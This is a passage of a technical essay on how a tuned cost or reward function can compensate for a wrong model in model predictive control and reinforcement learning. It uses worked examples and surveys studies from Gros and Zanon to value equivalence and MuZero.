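In the matrix notation of control engineering, which splits the mixed term into two equal halves, the three cost entries are 2.5, 1 and 2. The absorbed term is $1.5s^2 + 2sa$. It raises the penalty for being away from the target and lowers the cost of pushes towards the target, for which $sa$ is negative. The weight on effort is still 2, because the model is right about what a push does. With these costs, the infinite-horizon planner again uses a gain of 0.5. The stability condition holds comfortably, since the model predicts that the machine reaches its target in one step under that gain.

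| Planner's model | Costs | Gain | True total cost from distance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s' = s + a$ (true) | stated | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| $s' = 0.5s + a$ | stated | 0.19 | 3.17 |
| $s' = 0.5s + a$ | tuned | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| $s' = s + a$ (true) | tuned | 0.77 | 2.30 |

The last row replaces the wrong model with the true one but keeps the tuned costs. The machine now pushes too hard, and its cost is about 15 per cent above the optimum, though lower than before any tuning.

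Gros and Zanon's own wrong model errs in the other direction. It is $s' = 2s + a$, which has the distance doubling whenever nobody pushes. The altered cost becomes

$$\hat L(s,a) = 3s^2 + 4sa + 4a^2 - 2(2s + a)^2 = -5s^2 - 4sa + 2a^2.$$

The coefficient of $s^2$ is now $-5$, so the cost rewards the planner for being far from its target, and no one would guess the designer's goal from reading it. Yet with a finite horizon and a terminal cost of $2s^2$, the planner still uses a gain of 0.5, as the theorem requires. The advantage is $(s + 2a)^2$, which is zero in every state when $a = -0.5s$.

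Without the terminal cost, the construction fails. Under a gain of 0.5, the model predicts that the distance grows by a factor of 1.5 each step, which violates the stability condition. The predicted cost over $N$ steps is $2s^2 - 2(2.25)^N s^2$, which falls without limit as the horizon lengthens, so an unrestricted planner would choose plans in which the machine moves ever farther from its target. The usual solution method avoids this by considering only policies that the model predicts will bring the machine to its target. The best of these has a gain of 4/3. On the real machine, that gain overshoots the target by a third of the distance at every step and gives a total cost of 5.125. The wrong model with the stated costs gives a gain of 1.57 and a total cost of 8.75, so in this instance the altered cost recovers only part of the loss.

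These costs also work badly with a correct model. A planner that looks one step ahead with the true dynamics and the terminal cost $2s^2$ would minimise $-5s^2 - 4sa + 2a^2 + 2(s+a)^2 = -3s^2 + 4a^2$. The best push is zero, so the machine would stay where it was.

### Using the advantage as the cost

If the optimal policy $\pi^*$ has zero advantage in every state, the advantage can serve as the stage cost, with a terminal cost of zero. The predicted cost of any policy is then a discounted sum of advantages, none of which is negative, and $\pi^*$ makes them all zero. This argument doesn't depend on the dynamics, so the planner returns the optimal policy under any model, even one in which the state never changes. In the worked example, the planner would minimise $(s+2a)^2$, which it could do using only the current state.

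Gros and Zanon mention a cost of this kind in their quadratic example and note that the resulting value function is zero. The planner acts correctly but predicts a total cost of zero from every state, so its predictions no longer distinguish high-cost states from low-cost ones. With the altered cost $\hat L$, the predicted totals stay correct.

Potential shaping connects the two. Rearranging the definition of $\hat L$ gives

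$$\hat L(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[V^*(s') \mid s,a\big] - V^*(s) = A^*(s,a).$$

The left side is the altered cost after shaping with the potential $V^*$, with averages taken under the wrong model. For a planner that uses this model, $\hat L$ and $A^*$ therefore rank all policies the same way. Each wrong model has its own altered cost, but shaping turns all these costs into the same advantage function.

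An advantage function gives the relative value of every action in every state, so a planner that has one can choose the best action without planning ahead. The theorem can tolerate such bad models because it lets the altered cost contain whatever part of the solution the model lacks. When the model is nearly correct, the altered cost stays close to the stated one and the planner still relies mostly on the model to choose actions, but as the model gets worse, the cost has to contain more of the solution.

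Reward learning can also produce an advantage function by accident. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines a common method that assumes people compare short clips of behaviour by the reward collected in them. If people instead compare clips by regret, meaning how far the actions fell short of the best available ones, the method learns the optimal advantage while its users believe they have learned a reward. If the learned function is free of error, a planner that maximises it still behaves optimally in the original task, for the reason just given, so its behaviour would not reveal the mistake to the users.

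### Simulations

Gros and Zanon tested the idea on two simulated systems using Q-learning, a form of trial-and-error learning. After each step, the method compares the cost predicted for an action with the observed cost of that step plus the cost predicted from the next state. It then adjusts the planner's parameters to reduce the difference.

The first system has two state variables and a ten-step planning horizon. The goal is to hold both variables at zero, but the first must not fall below zero, and random disturbances keep pushing it down. Violations carry a large penalty. The controller's initial model has somewhat inaccurate coefficients and leaves out the disturbances. Q-learning could adjust the coefficients, add a constant to the predicted state, shift the limits and add a linear term to the cost. At first, the first variable often fell below zero and the controller reacted with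 large corrections. As learning went on, the controller began to avoid these violations, mainly through the linear cost term and the constant in the model.

The coefficients did not converge to those of the simulated system, even though Q-learning was free to change them. Gros and Zanon remark that the method doesn't perform system identification, the engineers' term for fitting a model to data. When they froze the model and tuned only the other parameters, the controller still improved, mostly by tightening the limits, but it didn't perform as well as when the model was tuned too. By the theorem, there is a cost with which the frozen model would have been good enough, but the few adjustable terms in this controller apparently couldn't represent it.

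The second system is an evaporator that concentrates a liquid. The controller sets a pressure and a flow, and the product's concentration must be at least 25 per cent. The planner's model treats the feed concentration, another flow and two temperatures as constant, but in the simulation they vary at random. Q-learning adjusted the stage and terminal costs, the limits on the state, and a constant added to the model. The tuned controller kept the concentration higher than before, which left a margin above the 25 per cent minimum. It incurred costs about 7 per cent lower than a controller whose cost functions came from an earlier method based on the nominal model.

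In a further run, where the simulated evaporator behaved exactly as the model predicted, Q-learning left the parameters almost unchanged. The changes in the main run were therefore a response to the mismatch, as one would expect of absorption. But Q-learning altered the costs, limits and model together, so the 7 per cent does not measure how much the costs alone absorbed. The starting point also mattered. When learning began from a naive guess, the parameters had not settled after 100,000 samples, though performance had improved.

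Zanon, Gros and Bemporad (2019), in *Practical Reinforcement Learning of Stabilizing Economic MPC*, state that reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to find a physically meaningful model and does not need to. In a linear example, they halve all the model's coefficients and multiply the terminal cost by four. The terminal cost applies to the square of the predicted state, so the two changes cancel. The planner values every action exactly as before, and cost data cannot distinguish the two versions. Zanon and colleagues also prove that if the adjustable costs are flexible enough, engineers can fit the model with a separate identification procedure without harming the policy. With less flexible costs, fitting the model separately can harm the policy.

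Bahari Kordabad, Zanon and Gros (2022), in *Equivalence of Optimality Criteria for Markov Decision Process and Model Predictive Control*, extend the theorem to planners that don't discount, whose stability is easier to prove. The altered cost is then $Q^* - \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[V^*]$, which also makes up for the missing discount. One of their tests is a standard investment problem. Capital $s$ yields $5s^{0.34}$, the investor sets aside an amount $a$ as the next period's capital, and the benefit is the logarithm of what remains. In the wrong model, only 80 per cent of the investment survives. With the exact altered costs, the planner reproduces the optimal policy and value function.

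This match confirms the algebra but is a weak test of absorption. In this problem $V^*$ is a constant plus a multiple of $\ln s$, so losing a fifth of the capital shifts the predicted value by the same amount whatever the investor does. A planner that discounted properly would invest the optimal amount even with this wrong model and the stated cost. Only the part of the correction that replaces the discount affects behaviour.

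### The precursor in process optimisation

Chemical engineers had been correcting objectives instead of models for decades, as Marchetti, François and colleagues (2016) recount in *Modifier Adaptation for Real-Time Optimization*. The task is to find the steady settings at which a plant runs most cheaply without violating its limits. The intuitive method is to fit the model to new measurements, optimise the settings with the fitted model, and repeat. If the model has the wrong structure, for instance because it leaves out a chemical reaction, this procedure may settle on settings that are best for the model but not for the plant. In 1979 Roberts proposed adding a correction to the cost while still fitting the model, and modifier adaptation later dropped the fitting.

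Let $u$ be the settings, $\Phi_p(u)$ the plant's true cost and $\Phi(u)$ the cost according to the model. At the current settings $u_k$, engineers estimate how steeply each cost changes, and they choose the next settings by minimising

$$\Phi(u) + \lambda_k^{\top} u, \qquad \lambda_k = \nabla\Phi_p(u_k) - \nabla\Phi(u_k).$$

The modifier $\lambda_k$ is the difference between the true slope and the model's slope. Limits on the plant's operation get similar corrections.

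For instance, suppose a plant's true cost is $(u-3)^2$ and the model has $2(u-1)^2$. The model's optimum is $u = 1$. The true slope there is $-4$ and the model's slope is 0, so the modifier is $-4$, and minimising $2(u-1)^2 - 4u$ gives $u = 2$. The next rounds give 2.5 and 2.75, and $u$ approaches the true optimum, 3, where the modifier is $-8$. The software is then minimising a cost that includes a bonus of 8 for each unit of $u$, although the plant has no such income and the model is as wrong as at the start.

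Marchetti and colleagues state the general result that if the procedure converges to an optimum of the corrected problem, the settings meet the first-order optimality conditions of the real plant. This means no small change in the settings gives a first-order improvement within the limits. Convergence needs further assumptions, and engineers often take partial steps to avoid overreacting to noise. The model also has to have the right kind of curvature. If the true cost is $u_1^2 + u_2^2$, the model $u_1^2 + u_2^4$ is adequate but $u_1^2 - u_2^4$ is not, although both have the right slopes at the optimum. The second model curves downward along $u_2$, and a linear correction can't change its curvature. Gros and Zanon's altered cost doesn't have this restriction because it can be any function of state and action.

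Marchetti and colleagues consider a version that also corrects the curvature, and they set the model to zero everywhere. The modifiers then contain all the information about the plant, much as the advantage does in the control problem.

The practical difficulty is measuring the true slopes. An engineer has to vary the settings of a running plant and estimate the effects from noisy measurements, and more settings require more experiments. del Rio Chanona, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization*, call this the biggest burden of the approach. They replace the linear correction with a flexible statistical estimate of the mismatch between plant and model, fitted to past measurements.

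Gros and Zanon cite modifier adaptation as the origin of their idea. In that method, the correction is a separate term with a known purpose, the modifier, which engineers re-estimate at each new operating point. If they improved the model, the next estimate of $\lambda$ would shrink. In a stage cost learned through Q-learning, nothing marks which part is the correction.

### What the theorem leaves open

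The altered cost contains $Q^*$ and $V^*$ for the true dynamics. Anyone who already knew $Q^*$ could act optimally without a model or a planner, by choosing the action with the lowest $Q^*$. The formula therefore gives no practical way to find the cost, and Bahari Kordabad and colleagues acknowledge that finding it requires the true value functions. For this reason, the later controllers built on the theorem tune adjustable costs on data.

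Tuning may not find the altered cost. Gros and Zanon say that in most non-trivial cases no setting of the parameters reproduces it exactly, because it can be very intricate. Even if a suitable setting exists, reinforcement learning may stop at a worse one. In *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2026), Kungurtsev, Di Frenna and colleagues design a robot carer and avoid the first problem by assuming that the theorem's stage costs, terminal costs and constraints can approximate any function accurately. But a cost that can approximate any function can also approximate the advantage, and every model works with the advantage as its cost. Under that assumption, it is hardly surprising that some cost compensates for a wrong model. It is harder to establish whether a cost with a few dozen parameters, tuned on limited data, can do so.

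The theorem also takes the model as given. *Optimality Conditions for Model Predictive Control* (Anand, Bahari Kordabad and colleagues, 2024) points out that the results on adjusting costs don't specify how to construct a model with which the planner can be optimal. The model must also meet the theorem's conditions. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues note that for linear systems without constraints, every linear model satisfies the finiteness condition over a finite horizon. With constraints, the model must also predict that the optimal policy respects them. The stability condition for an infinite horizon rules out some linear models even without constraints, and models closer to the real system are more likely to satisfy it.

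Finally, the correction is specific to one task, because the absorbed term contains $V^*$ and so depends on the stated cost and the discount factor as well as on the dynamics. In the worked example with the model $s' = 0.5s + a$, the absorbed term is $S(0.75s^2 + sa)$, where $S$ is the coefficient in $V^*$. If the weight on effort in the cost rises from 2 to 6, $S$ rises from 2 to 3, and the absorbed term should grow by half even though the model's error has not changed. An engineer who enters the new weight but keeps the old correction gets a gain of 0.27 instead of the optimal 0.33. The loss is small here, about 3 per cent, but one cannot compute the correction from the model's error alone and reuse it for a new objective. The same dependence appears in reward learning, where swapping the two sets of probabilities makes the formula describe what an observer infers from someone with false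 beliefs.

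## Experiments in which tuned objectives made up for poor models

Gros and Zanon's theorem does not establish whether a search over a few weights, on limited data, will find a cost function that compensates for a wrong model. Experiments suggest that such a search often comes close enough to be useful. But few of them distinguish compensating for a wrong model from compensating for the planner's other faults, and researchers rarely report trying a tuned objective with a different model.

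### The optimal reward problem

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto began this line of work in 2009, and Sorg continued it with Singh and Lewis. They look for the reward that makes an agent score highest by its designer's reward. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, a 2019 paper of that title, calls this the optimal reward problem and applies the score to an agent's whole lifetime of learning. In symbols,

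$$R^{\dagger} = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_D(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, \text{the agent pursues } R\Big],$$

where $R_D$ is the designer's reward and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidates. If the candidates include $R_D$ itself, the winner cannot score lower than $R_D$ on the environments used for the search. What an experiment can show is how large the gain is and whether it carries over to other environments.

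*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) defines the best reward for a specific combination of agent and environment, so a better planner may need a different one. It also describes a 2010 algorithm by Sorg and colleagues for agents that plan by look-ahead search, which treats the reward as a parameter of the planner and adjusts it step by step to raise the designer's score. The planner itself never changes, so only the reward can correct for its weaknesses.

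This work tuned the reward solely to compensate for the agent's limits, including a wrong model. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014), a survey, also mentions limited reasoning and, in some cases, facts about the environment that the agent can't observe. It adds that the same researchers later considered how to divide computing time between improving the reward and planning the next action.

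### Rewards for images that never occur

A wrong model can also predict situations that never arise in reality, and an ordinary reward function doesn't specify what those are worth. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) illustrates this with a simple video game in which a ship fires bullets at three targets. The agent loses 1 point for each shot and gains 10 for an ordinary hit or 20 for a hit in the middle. Its model predicts each pixel of the next image from the surrounding patch of 7 by 5 pixels. For some pixels, the patch is too small to include the approaching bullet, so the model predicts the explosion incorrectly.

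The real game never displays this faulty image, so its value can't be learned from ordinary data. Even a reward function that is perfect for the real game could assign it any number. Talvitie assigns it 20, because the shot would have hit the middle in the real game.

To learn such values, one runs the model and the game side by side with the same actions, and trains the reward function to give the model's image the points that the game paid at that step. Talvitie proves that the resulting error in the planner's valuations is at most

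$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,|R(s_t,a_t) - \hat R(z_t,a_t)|\,\big],$$

where $s_t$ is the real state, $z_t$ is the model's state after the same actions, and $\hat R$ is the learned reward. The proof assumes a deterministic environment and simulated actions that don't depend on the current state. Earlier bounds counted every wrong state as the largest possible reward error. Under this one, a wrong state does no harm if it carries the right reward.

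The compensation was intentional, and Talvitie reports that it can dramatically improve control when the model is flawed. With such a model, planning can fail catastrophically when the reward function is learned in the usual way, or even when it is perfect.

Talvitie notes that treating the faulty image as a 20-point hit is right only for this model. A perfect model would never produce the image, so the 20 points would do no harm. The danger is greater when a model's mistakes look like real situations. If a model placed every bullet slightly too far to the left, for example, the method would learn to assign 20 points to what looks like an ordinary 10-point hit, and that reward would mislead a planner with an accurate model.

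### Short horizons, local search and wind

Jain and colleagues tested several planner faults separately in their driving simulator. The cost is a weighted sum of features such as speed, collisions and distance from the lane centre. An evolutionary search tries 85 sets of weights, simulating the whole drive with each and scoring the result by the true cost.

In the scenario with the slow car ahead, where the planner's horizon is too short, tuning cut the true cost by 86 per cent. In a second scenario, the planner improves a single initial plan by small changes and gets stuck in the left lane. Tuning cut the true cost there by 24 per cent. In another, the robot car follows a driver who has yet to choose a lane. The planner doesn't account for being able to replan once the driver has chosen, so it brakes too early. Tuning made the robot car hold its speed and wait, which reduced the true cost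 by 49 per cent. The planner's model of the car's motion was exact in all these tests, so none of the gains came from correcting wrong dynamics.

Jain and colleagues inspected these tuned costs. To get the short-sighted car to change lanes, the search penalised it for driving in the centre of its lane, although the true cost has no lane preference. For the car stuck on the left, the search lowered the penalty for collisions and raised the penalty for being far from the right lane, and the car then slowed down and merged as intended.

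To test a wrong model, Jain and colleagues added a small random force to the simulator to represent a crosswind, and left it out of the planner's model. They repeated the search in each scenario, and the new cost functions performed about as well as the earlier ones had in calm air. The planner still had its other faults, so the gain comes from compensating for those as well as for the wind. Running the calm-weather cost functions in the wind would have helped to separate the two effects, but they don't report doing so. They describe the tuned weights only for the calm cases, and they didn't try the wind-tuned cost functions with a planner whose model included the wind.

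### A correction computed from the dynamics

Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, write the correction down explicitly. Their agent practises in one environment, such as a simulator or a learned model, and then has to perform in another. With $\hat P$ for the practice dynamics and $P$ for the real ones, they add to the reward

$$\Delta r(s,a,s') = \log P(s' \mid s,a) - \log \hat P(s' \mid s,a).$$

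The term $\Delta r$ penalizes a transition that is more likely in the practice environment than in the real one, and is zero if the transition is equally likely in both. Eysenbach and colleagues calculate it without knowing these probabilities, by training two classifiers to predict which environment a transition comes from. Both classifiers take the starting state and action as input, but only one also takes the resulting state. Comparing their outputs gives $\Delta r$.

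One of Eysenbach and colleagues' examples is an archer who practises outdoors, where the wind usually blows from left to right, and competes indoors. Outdoors, the ordinary reward is highest at an angle of $-0.8$, slightly to the left, while the modified reward is highest close to straight ahead, the angle that works indoors. Their plot of the reward for every angle shows that an archer who follows the modified reward scores poorly on the windy practice range. The modified reward is useful because maximizing it sacrifices performance in the world that the practice model describes.

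They also trained simulated robots that were intact in the practice environment but had a disabled joint in the real task, and a running robot that met an obstacle only in the real task. On three of the four tasks, the method matched or beat direct training in the real task, with 5 to 10 times less real experience. On a robot arm, they measured the correction but did not use it in training for the first 100,000 steps. Its value fell as the arm came to rely on the joint that was disabled in the real task. Once they included the correction, its value rose, reaching zero after about a million steps. By then the arm was making only movements that worked the same way in both environments.

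This correction differs from Gros and Zanon's absorbed term. Averaged over the practice dynamics, $\Delta r$ is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and so it is never positive. Take the van again, with a true jam probability of 0.4 and a modelled one of 0.2. The average correction for the motorway is

$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.8} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.2} \approx -0.09.$$

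If the two probabilities are swapped, so that the model overestimates the motorway's cost, the logarithmic correction is still a penalty, about $-0.10$. But the absorbed term adds 7 to the motorway's cost when the model underestimates it and subtracts 7 when the model overestimates it. The logarithmic correction discourages actions whose results the model mispredicts, but doesn't measure the value of those results. With costs of 10 to 40, a penalty of 0.09 would be too small to move the van off the motorway.

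For this reason, Eysenbach and colleagues' guarantee requires that the best policy for the real world earn a similar reward in the practice environment. But the correction depends only on the two sets of dynamics, so it can stay the same when the task changes, whereas the absorbed term has to be recalculated.

### Controllers with a fixed or simplified model

*Intersection of Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Optimization for Intelligent Control* tests fairly directly, on a simulated chemical reactor, whether a tuned cost can absorb model errors. Several coefficients of the planner's model are wrong by 10 to 20 per cent. The stated cost penalises departures from target values for volume, concentration, temperature and two flows, and the tuning adjusts the planner's own cost until the stated cost is low. Within 600 simulated episodes of three minutes each, the tuned planner performed close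 to a controller with a perfect model. Plain reinforcement learning needed about 350 episodes to get near that level and was less accurate than the paper's combined method.

The compensation was intentional, but the published results show curves of performance, states and inputs, not the tuned weights. The adjustable cost includes linear terms, which can shift a target. For example, adding $-4x$ to the cost $(x-100)^2$ moves its minimum from 100 to 102. A planner whose model predicts values 2 units too high could need this shift to reach a true value of 100, but someone who later read the cost would take 102 for the desired value. Without the weights, one can't tell whether anything similar happened in the reactor.

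*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC* (Zarrouki, Thobani and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated racing cars. The planner's model is fixed, and its tyres, aerodynamics and load transfer are simpler than the simulator's. Every 0.02 seconds, a neural network sets seven cost weights, which cover tracking errors and the smoothness of steering and acceleration. A separate, fixed performance loss scores the driving.

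Zarrouki and colleagues' comparison of training methods is weak evidence of how much the wrong model matters. One method, which adjusts the weights using the results the planner's model predicts, reached a total return of $-81.87$ on the Monza track. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses the results in the simulator, reached $-38.31$, and the best of their combined methods reached $-33.17$. Only a method that sees actual results can correct for the model's errors. But reinforcement learning also explored more widely and used 1.94 million samples instead of 6,000, so we don't know how much of the gap comes from the model's errors.

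When Zarrouki and colleagues hid the car's recent tracking errors from the network, the loss under ordinary reinforcement learning more than doubled. Those errors are one of the few signs the network has that the planning model is wrong. The researchers also correlated the weights with speed, curvature and one another, but they warn that the correlations don't establish causes. The trained networks also did well on two new tracks with the same planning model.

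In *Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion*, the planner uses a simplified model of the robot's momentum and joints. The tuning was meant to correct for both this simplification and the short planning horizon. It raised the weights on the plan's final state and the penalties on joint torques, and slightly lowered the penalties on the swinging foot's path.

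After simulated pushes, the robot settled 31 per cent sooner with tuned settings than with manual ones. Its settling time fell from 0.053 to 0.037 seconds over six trials, with a standard deviation of 0.010 in each case. The largest error after a push fell by about 5 per cent and the overall tracking error by about 1 per cent. The tuning also adjusted gains inside the model, so these modest improvements are not all due to the cost function.

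In *Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control*, Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues (2023) train a neural network to set a racing drone's planning costs from what the drone observes. Training rewards progress towards the next gate and penalises crashes. The main shortcoming here is that the planner looks only a short way ahead, and the learned costs compensate by drawing the drone towards later gates. The model itself includes the limits of the individual rotors.

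In one test, a gust that never occurred in training pushed the drone with a force of one and a half times its weight while it flew between heights of 10 and 8 metres. The drone completed 83 per cent of runs, compared with 6.5 per cent for a neural network without a planner and none for a planner that followed a precomputed path. Tuning the cost function cannot have compensated for a gust that never occurred during tuning, so the robustness must come from something else, probably the replanning. The drone completed only 64 per cent of runs on the same vertical track without wind, so the two tests presumably differed in other ways as well.

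Romero and colleagues found that the costs were related to the curvature of the learned value function. When they varied the drone's mass, inertia and turning limits after training, success rates remained high. They attribute this to the planner's access to a model of the dynamics.

### The best objective can depend on the predictor

A planner can also fail when its model is good. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Joyjeet Singh, 2026) studies a world model that turns each camera image into a list of 192 numbers and predicts how the list will change. The planner must reach a goal in a space of two rooms separated by a wall with a door. It scores each plan by the squared distance between the predicted final list and the goal's list. With this objective, the planner reached only 26 per cent of goals 100 steps away.

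The predictions were good enough for the task. Even 75 steps ahead, their error was 19 per cent of the error from assuming that nothing moves. But the distance between lists stops growing once the goal is about 80 units away and shrinks beyond about 120, so walking away from the goal can look like progress.

Singh kept the same model and tried two other objectives. One computes the position from the list with a linear formula and measures the straight-line distance to the goal. The other uses a small neural network trained on recordings to estimate how many steps separate two images. Singh also tested a less accurate predictor that the original developers had released.

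| Planning objective | Goals reached, one-step prediction error 0.116 | Goals reached, one-step prediction error 0.410 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance between lists | 26% | 14% |
| Straight-line distance from decoded position | 88% | 70% |
| Learned number of steps | 98% | 34% |

With the accurate predictor, the learned objective does better because it takes the wall into account. For pairs of places equally far apart, its penalty is 24 per cent higher if the wall lies between them. With the less accurate predictor, the planner gives the network lists that no real image would produce, and the network's error on such lists was 74 per cent higher than on real ones. Singh then retrained the network on predicted lists as well, which cut the difference to 11 per cent. The 34 per cent in the table is the result after this retraining.

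Most of the rise from 26 to 98 per cent isn't absorption, because the original objective was bad and the predictor was good. The retraining is closer to absorption, because the objective learns to interpret a particular model's mistakes, as in Talvitie's method. Singh fitted each objective separately to each predictor, so the experiment shows that the best type of objective depends on the predictor, but it doesn't test one tuned objective on two models. The evidence comes from one environment, with one training run per predictor and 50 goals per test.

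### Designers who tune by hand

People who adjust rewards by trial and error can do the same thing unintentionally. In computer experiments with their grid world of hunger and thirst, Booth and colleagues confirmed that a reward can be overfitted to a learning algorithm, meaning that it works well with that algorithm and its settings but worse with others. They then watched experts write a reward, train an agent with it, look at the result and revise the reward, and found signs of overfitting there too.

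The task involved no wrong world model, so the designers were compensating for the way an algorithm learns. But Booth and colleagues kept the reward and replaced the component it had been tuned for, which most of the controller studies did not do.

### Whether keeping the stated cost is enough

Engineers could object that they lose nothing by tuning the objective, because they still have the stated one: the true driving cost for Jain and colleagues, the performance loss for Zarrouki and colleagues, and the stated cost for the reactor. In each case they use the stated objective to train the controller, and the tuned one is just a setting. If the model changes, they can run the search again.

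The people who ran these experiments can generally repeat the tuning for a new model, and the search is sometimes quick. Zarrouki and colleagues trained with 2 million samples in 45 minutes on a laptop. Tuning takes longer on real equipment, and 600 three-minute episodes in a real reactor would take 30 hours. Somebody also has to realise that a new model needs new tuning, and an engineer who receives only the finished controller has no stated cost function to tune against.

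Keeping the stated cost also protects only against failures that appear in the situations tested. In the scenario with the undecided driver, Jain and colleagues found that costs tuned on fewer than five starting positions often did worse than the true cost on new positions. In their other two scenarios, one starting position was enough.

The objection also assumes that the stated objective exists separately from the tuned one. The delivery company's manager typed 9 over the 4, so the old figure is lost unless someone wrote it down. A designer who works by trial and error may have written down only the reward that finally worked. When a reward is learned from people's choices, it may be the only explicit record of what they want.

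## When the model is trained to serve the objective

Engineers can also keep the stated objective and distort the model until the decisions are good. Suppose the shop with the perishable product forecasts demand as a single number. Demand averages 50 units, so a forecast of 50 has the smallest average squared error. But with that forecast the software orders 50 units, which costs 50 dollars a day. A forecast of 75 is less accurate, but it produces the right order and the minimum cost of 37.50 dollars. The software still uses the real prices, and the correction is in the forecast.

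That forecast works only for the prices it was made for. If the cost of running short rises from 3 to 9 dollars a unit, the best order is 90 units. An accurate forecast of 0 to 100 would lead to that order, but a forecast of 75 still leads to an order of 75, which costs about 11 dollars a day more than necessary.

### Which wrong models are good enough

Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal*, work out what a model must get right for a planner that uses the stated reward. It is enough if the action values computed with the model equal the true $Q^*$, or differ from it by the same constant everywhere, since a constant doesn't change which action is best. This holds if

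$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[V^*(s') \mid s,a\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[V^*(s') \mid s,a\big] = \Delta \quad \text{for all } s, a.$$

The left side, apart from the discount factor, is what the objective absorbs in Gros and Zanon's theorem. Here the objective stays fixed, so the model has to make the difference the same for all states and actions.

A weaker condition is that, in every state, the same action is best under the model and under the true dynamics. Anand and colleagues prove that this is necessary and sufficient for optimal decisions, and restate it in terms of advantages. The model's estimates of how much worse the other actions are can be wrong, as long as every other action still scores below the best one.

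In the van example with a true jam probability of 0.4, the motorway costs 29 and the side streets 25. Any modelled probability above about 0.29 sends the van down the side streets, so even a model in which the motorway is always jammed would pick the right route. To be right up to a constant, a model must preserve the difference of 4 between the two costs. It could put the chance of a jam at 0.5 on the motorway and 0.1 on the side streets, which adds 3.5 to both costs.

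Many models meet these conditions, and some are deterministic even though the world is random. A model in which the motorway always leads to moderate traffic, with a remaining cost of 19, gives the right total even if such traffic never occurs.

People usually fit models to predict the average or the most likely next state, and neither guarantees good decisions. Anand and colleagues identify cases where a model of the average is good enough, at least locally, mainly smooth systems that settle into a narrow range, such as a machine that has to hold a position. Problems about money often don't behave this way.

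In one simulation, a battery's owner pays twice as much for electricity as he gets for selling it. The best-fitting model leaves out the random changes in charge from local production and use. With this model, the planner's trades differed significantly from the optimal ones, because good trading uses much of the battery's range and runs it down to its lower limit.

In a second battery problem, they calculated models that satisfy the equation above for three values of $\Delta$. With $\Delta = 0.15$, the model made no prediction for some states, and with 0.10 its predictions jumped. With 0.11, the model was continuous and complete, but curved. The real battery's average behaviour is linear, so someone who read this model as a description of the battery would get that behaviour wrong.

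They also simulated a house in Trondheim with four heat pumps. The simulator was a linear model of the real house plus random noise, and the planner had the same model without the noise. The reward combined the electricity bill with a penalty for straying from 21 degrees. Adjusting the planner's model with Q-learning improved performance by about 9 per cent on average. The original model already predicted average temperatures almost perfectly, so the adjustment presumably made the predictions worse. The noise may not explain the whole gain, since the planner also looked only 12 hours ahead and replanned only every half hour.

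### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define more generally what it means for a model to be good enough for a purpose. They choose a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$ that assign a number to each state. A model with rewards $\tilde r$ and transitions $\tilde P$ is value equivalent to the real environment if, for every policy in $\Pi$ and every $v$ in $\mathcal V$,

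$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\tilde P}\big[\tilde r(s,a) + \gamma v(s')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma v(s')\big] \quad \text{in every state } s.$$

"Model" here includes the reward, and the equation constrains only the sum of reward and future value. If $\mathcal V$ contains a single function, an error in the transitions can cancel an error in the reward. Gros and Zanon's wrong model and altered cost are value equivalent to the truth in this way, for all policies and the single function $V^*$. A second function limits this cancellation, because subtracting one equation from the other removes the reward and leaves a condition on the transitions alone. As Grimm and colleagues add policies and functions, fewer models are value equivalent, until only the true one remains.

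They also prove that the model with the best statistical fit may not be value equivalent, even when the planner could have represented one that is. For their experiments, they collected data from random actions in two small grid-like tasks and a pole-balancing task, and limited how complex the model could be. Models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained to fit the transitions, particularly when the limits were tight. They fit the reward separately to observed rewards, so only the transitions were trained for value equivalence.

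A year later, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxed the requirement so that a model need only give the right total value for each policy. If the values are right for all deterministic policies, a planner that uses the model acts optimally. In a grid of four rooms, one such model contained many diagonal moves, which the real grid doesn't allow, but the errors balanced out and every policy still had its true value.

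### What MuZero's model can predict

DeepMind's MuZero learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without being given the rules. One network turns the board or screen into a hidden state, a list of numbers. A second predicts the next hidden state and the reward after each move, and a third estimates the position's value and suggests good moves. Training compares the predicted rewards, values and moves with the results of play and search, but does not require the hidden states to match future images. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this approach as a deliberate misspecification, in which the model predicts values correctly even where it gets observations wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a visually accurate model can be poor for control if it misses details that affect the reward.

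Grimm and colleagues prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that MuZero's training limits the model's error for the policy MuZero currently follows. Planning, however, requires comparing that policy with others. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how well the model supports this comparison in pole balancing, a moon-landing game and the Atari game Breakout, using 20 to 30 trained agents for each.

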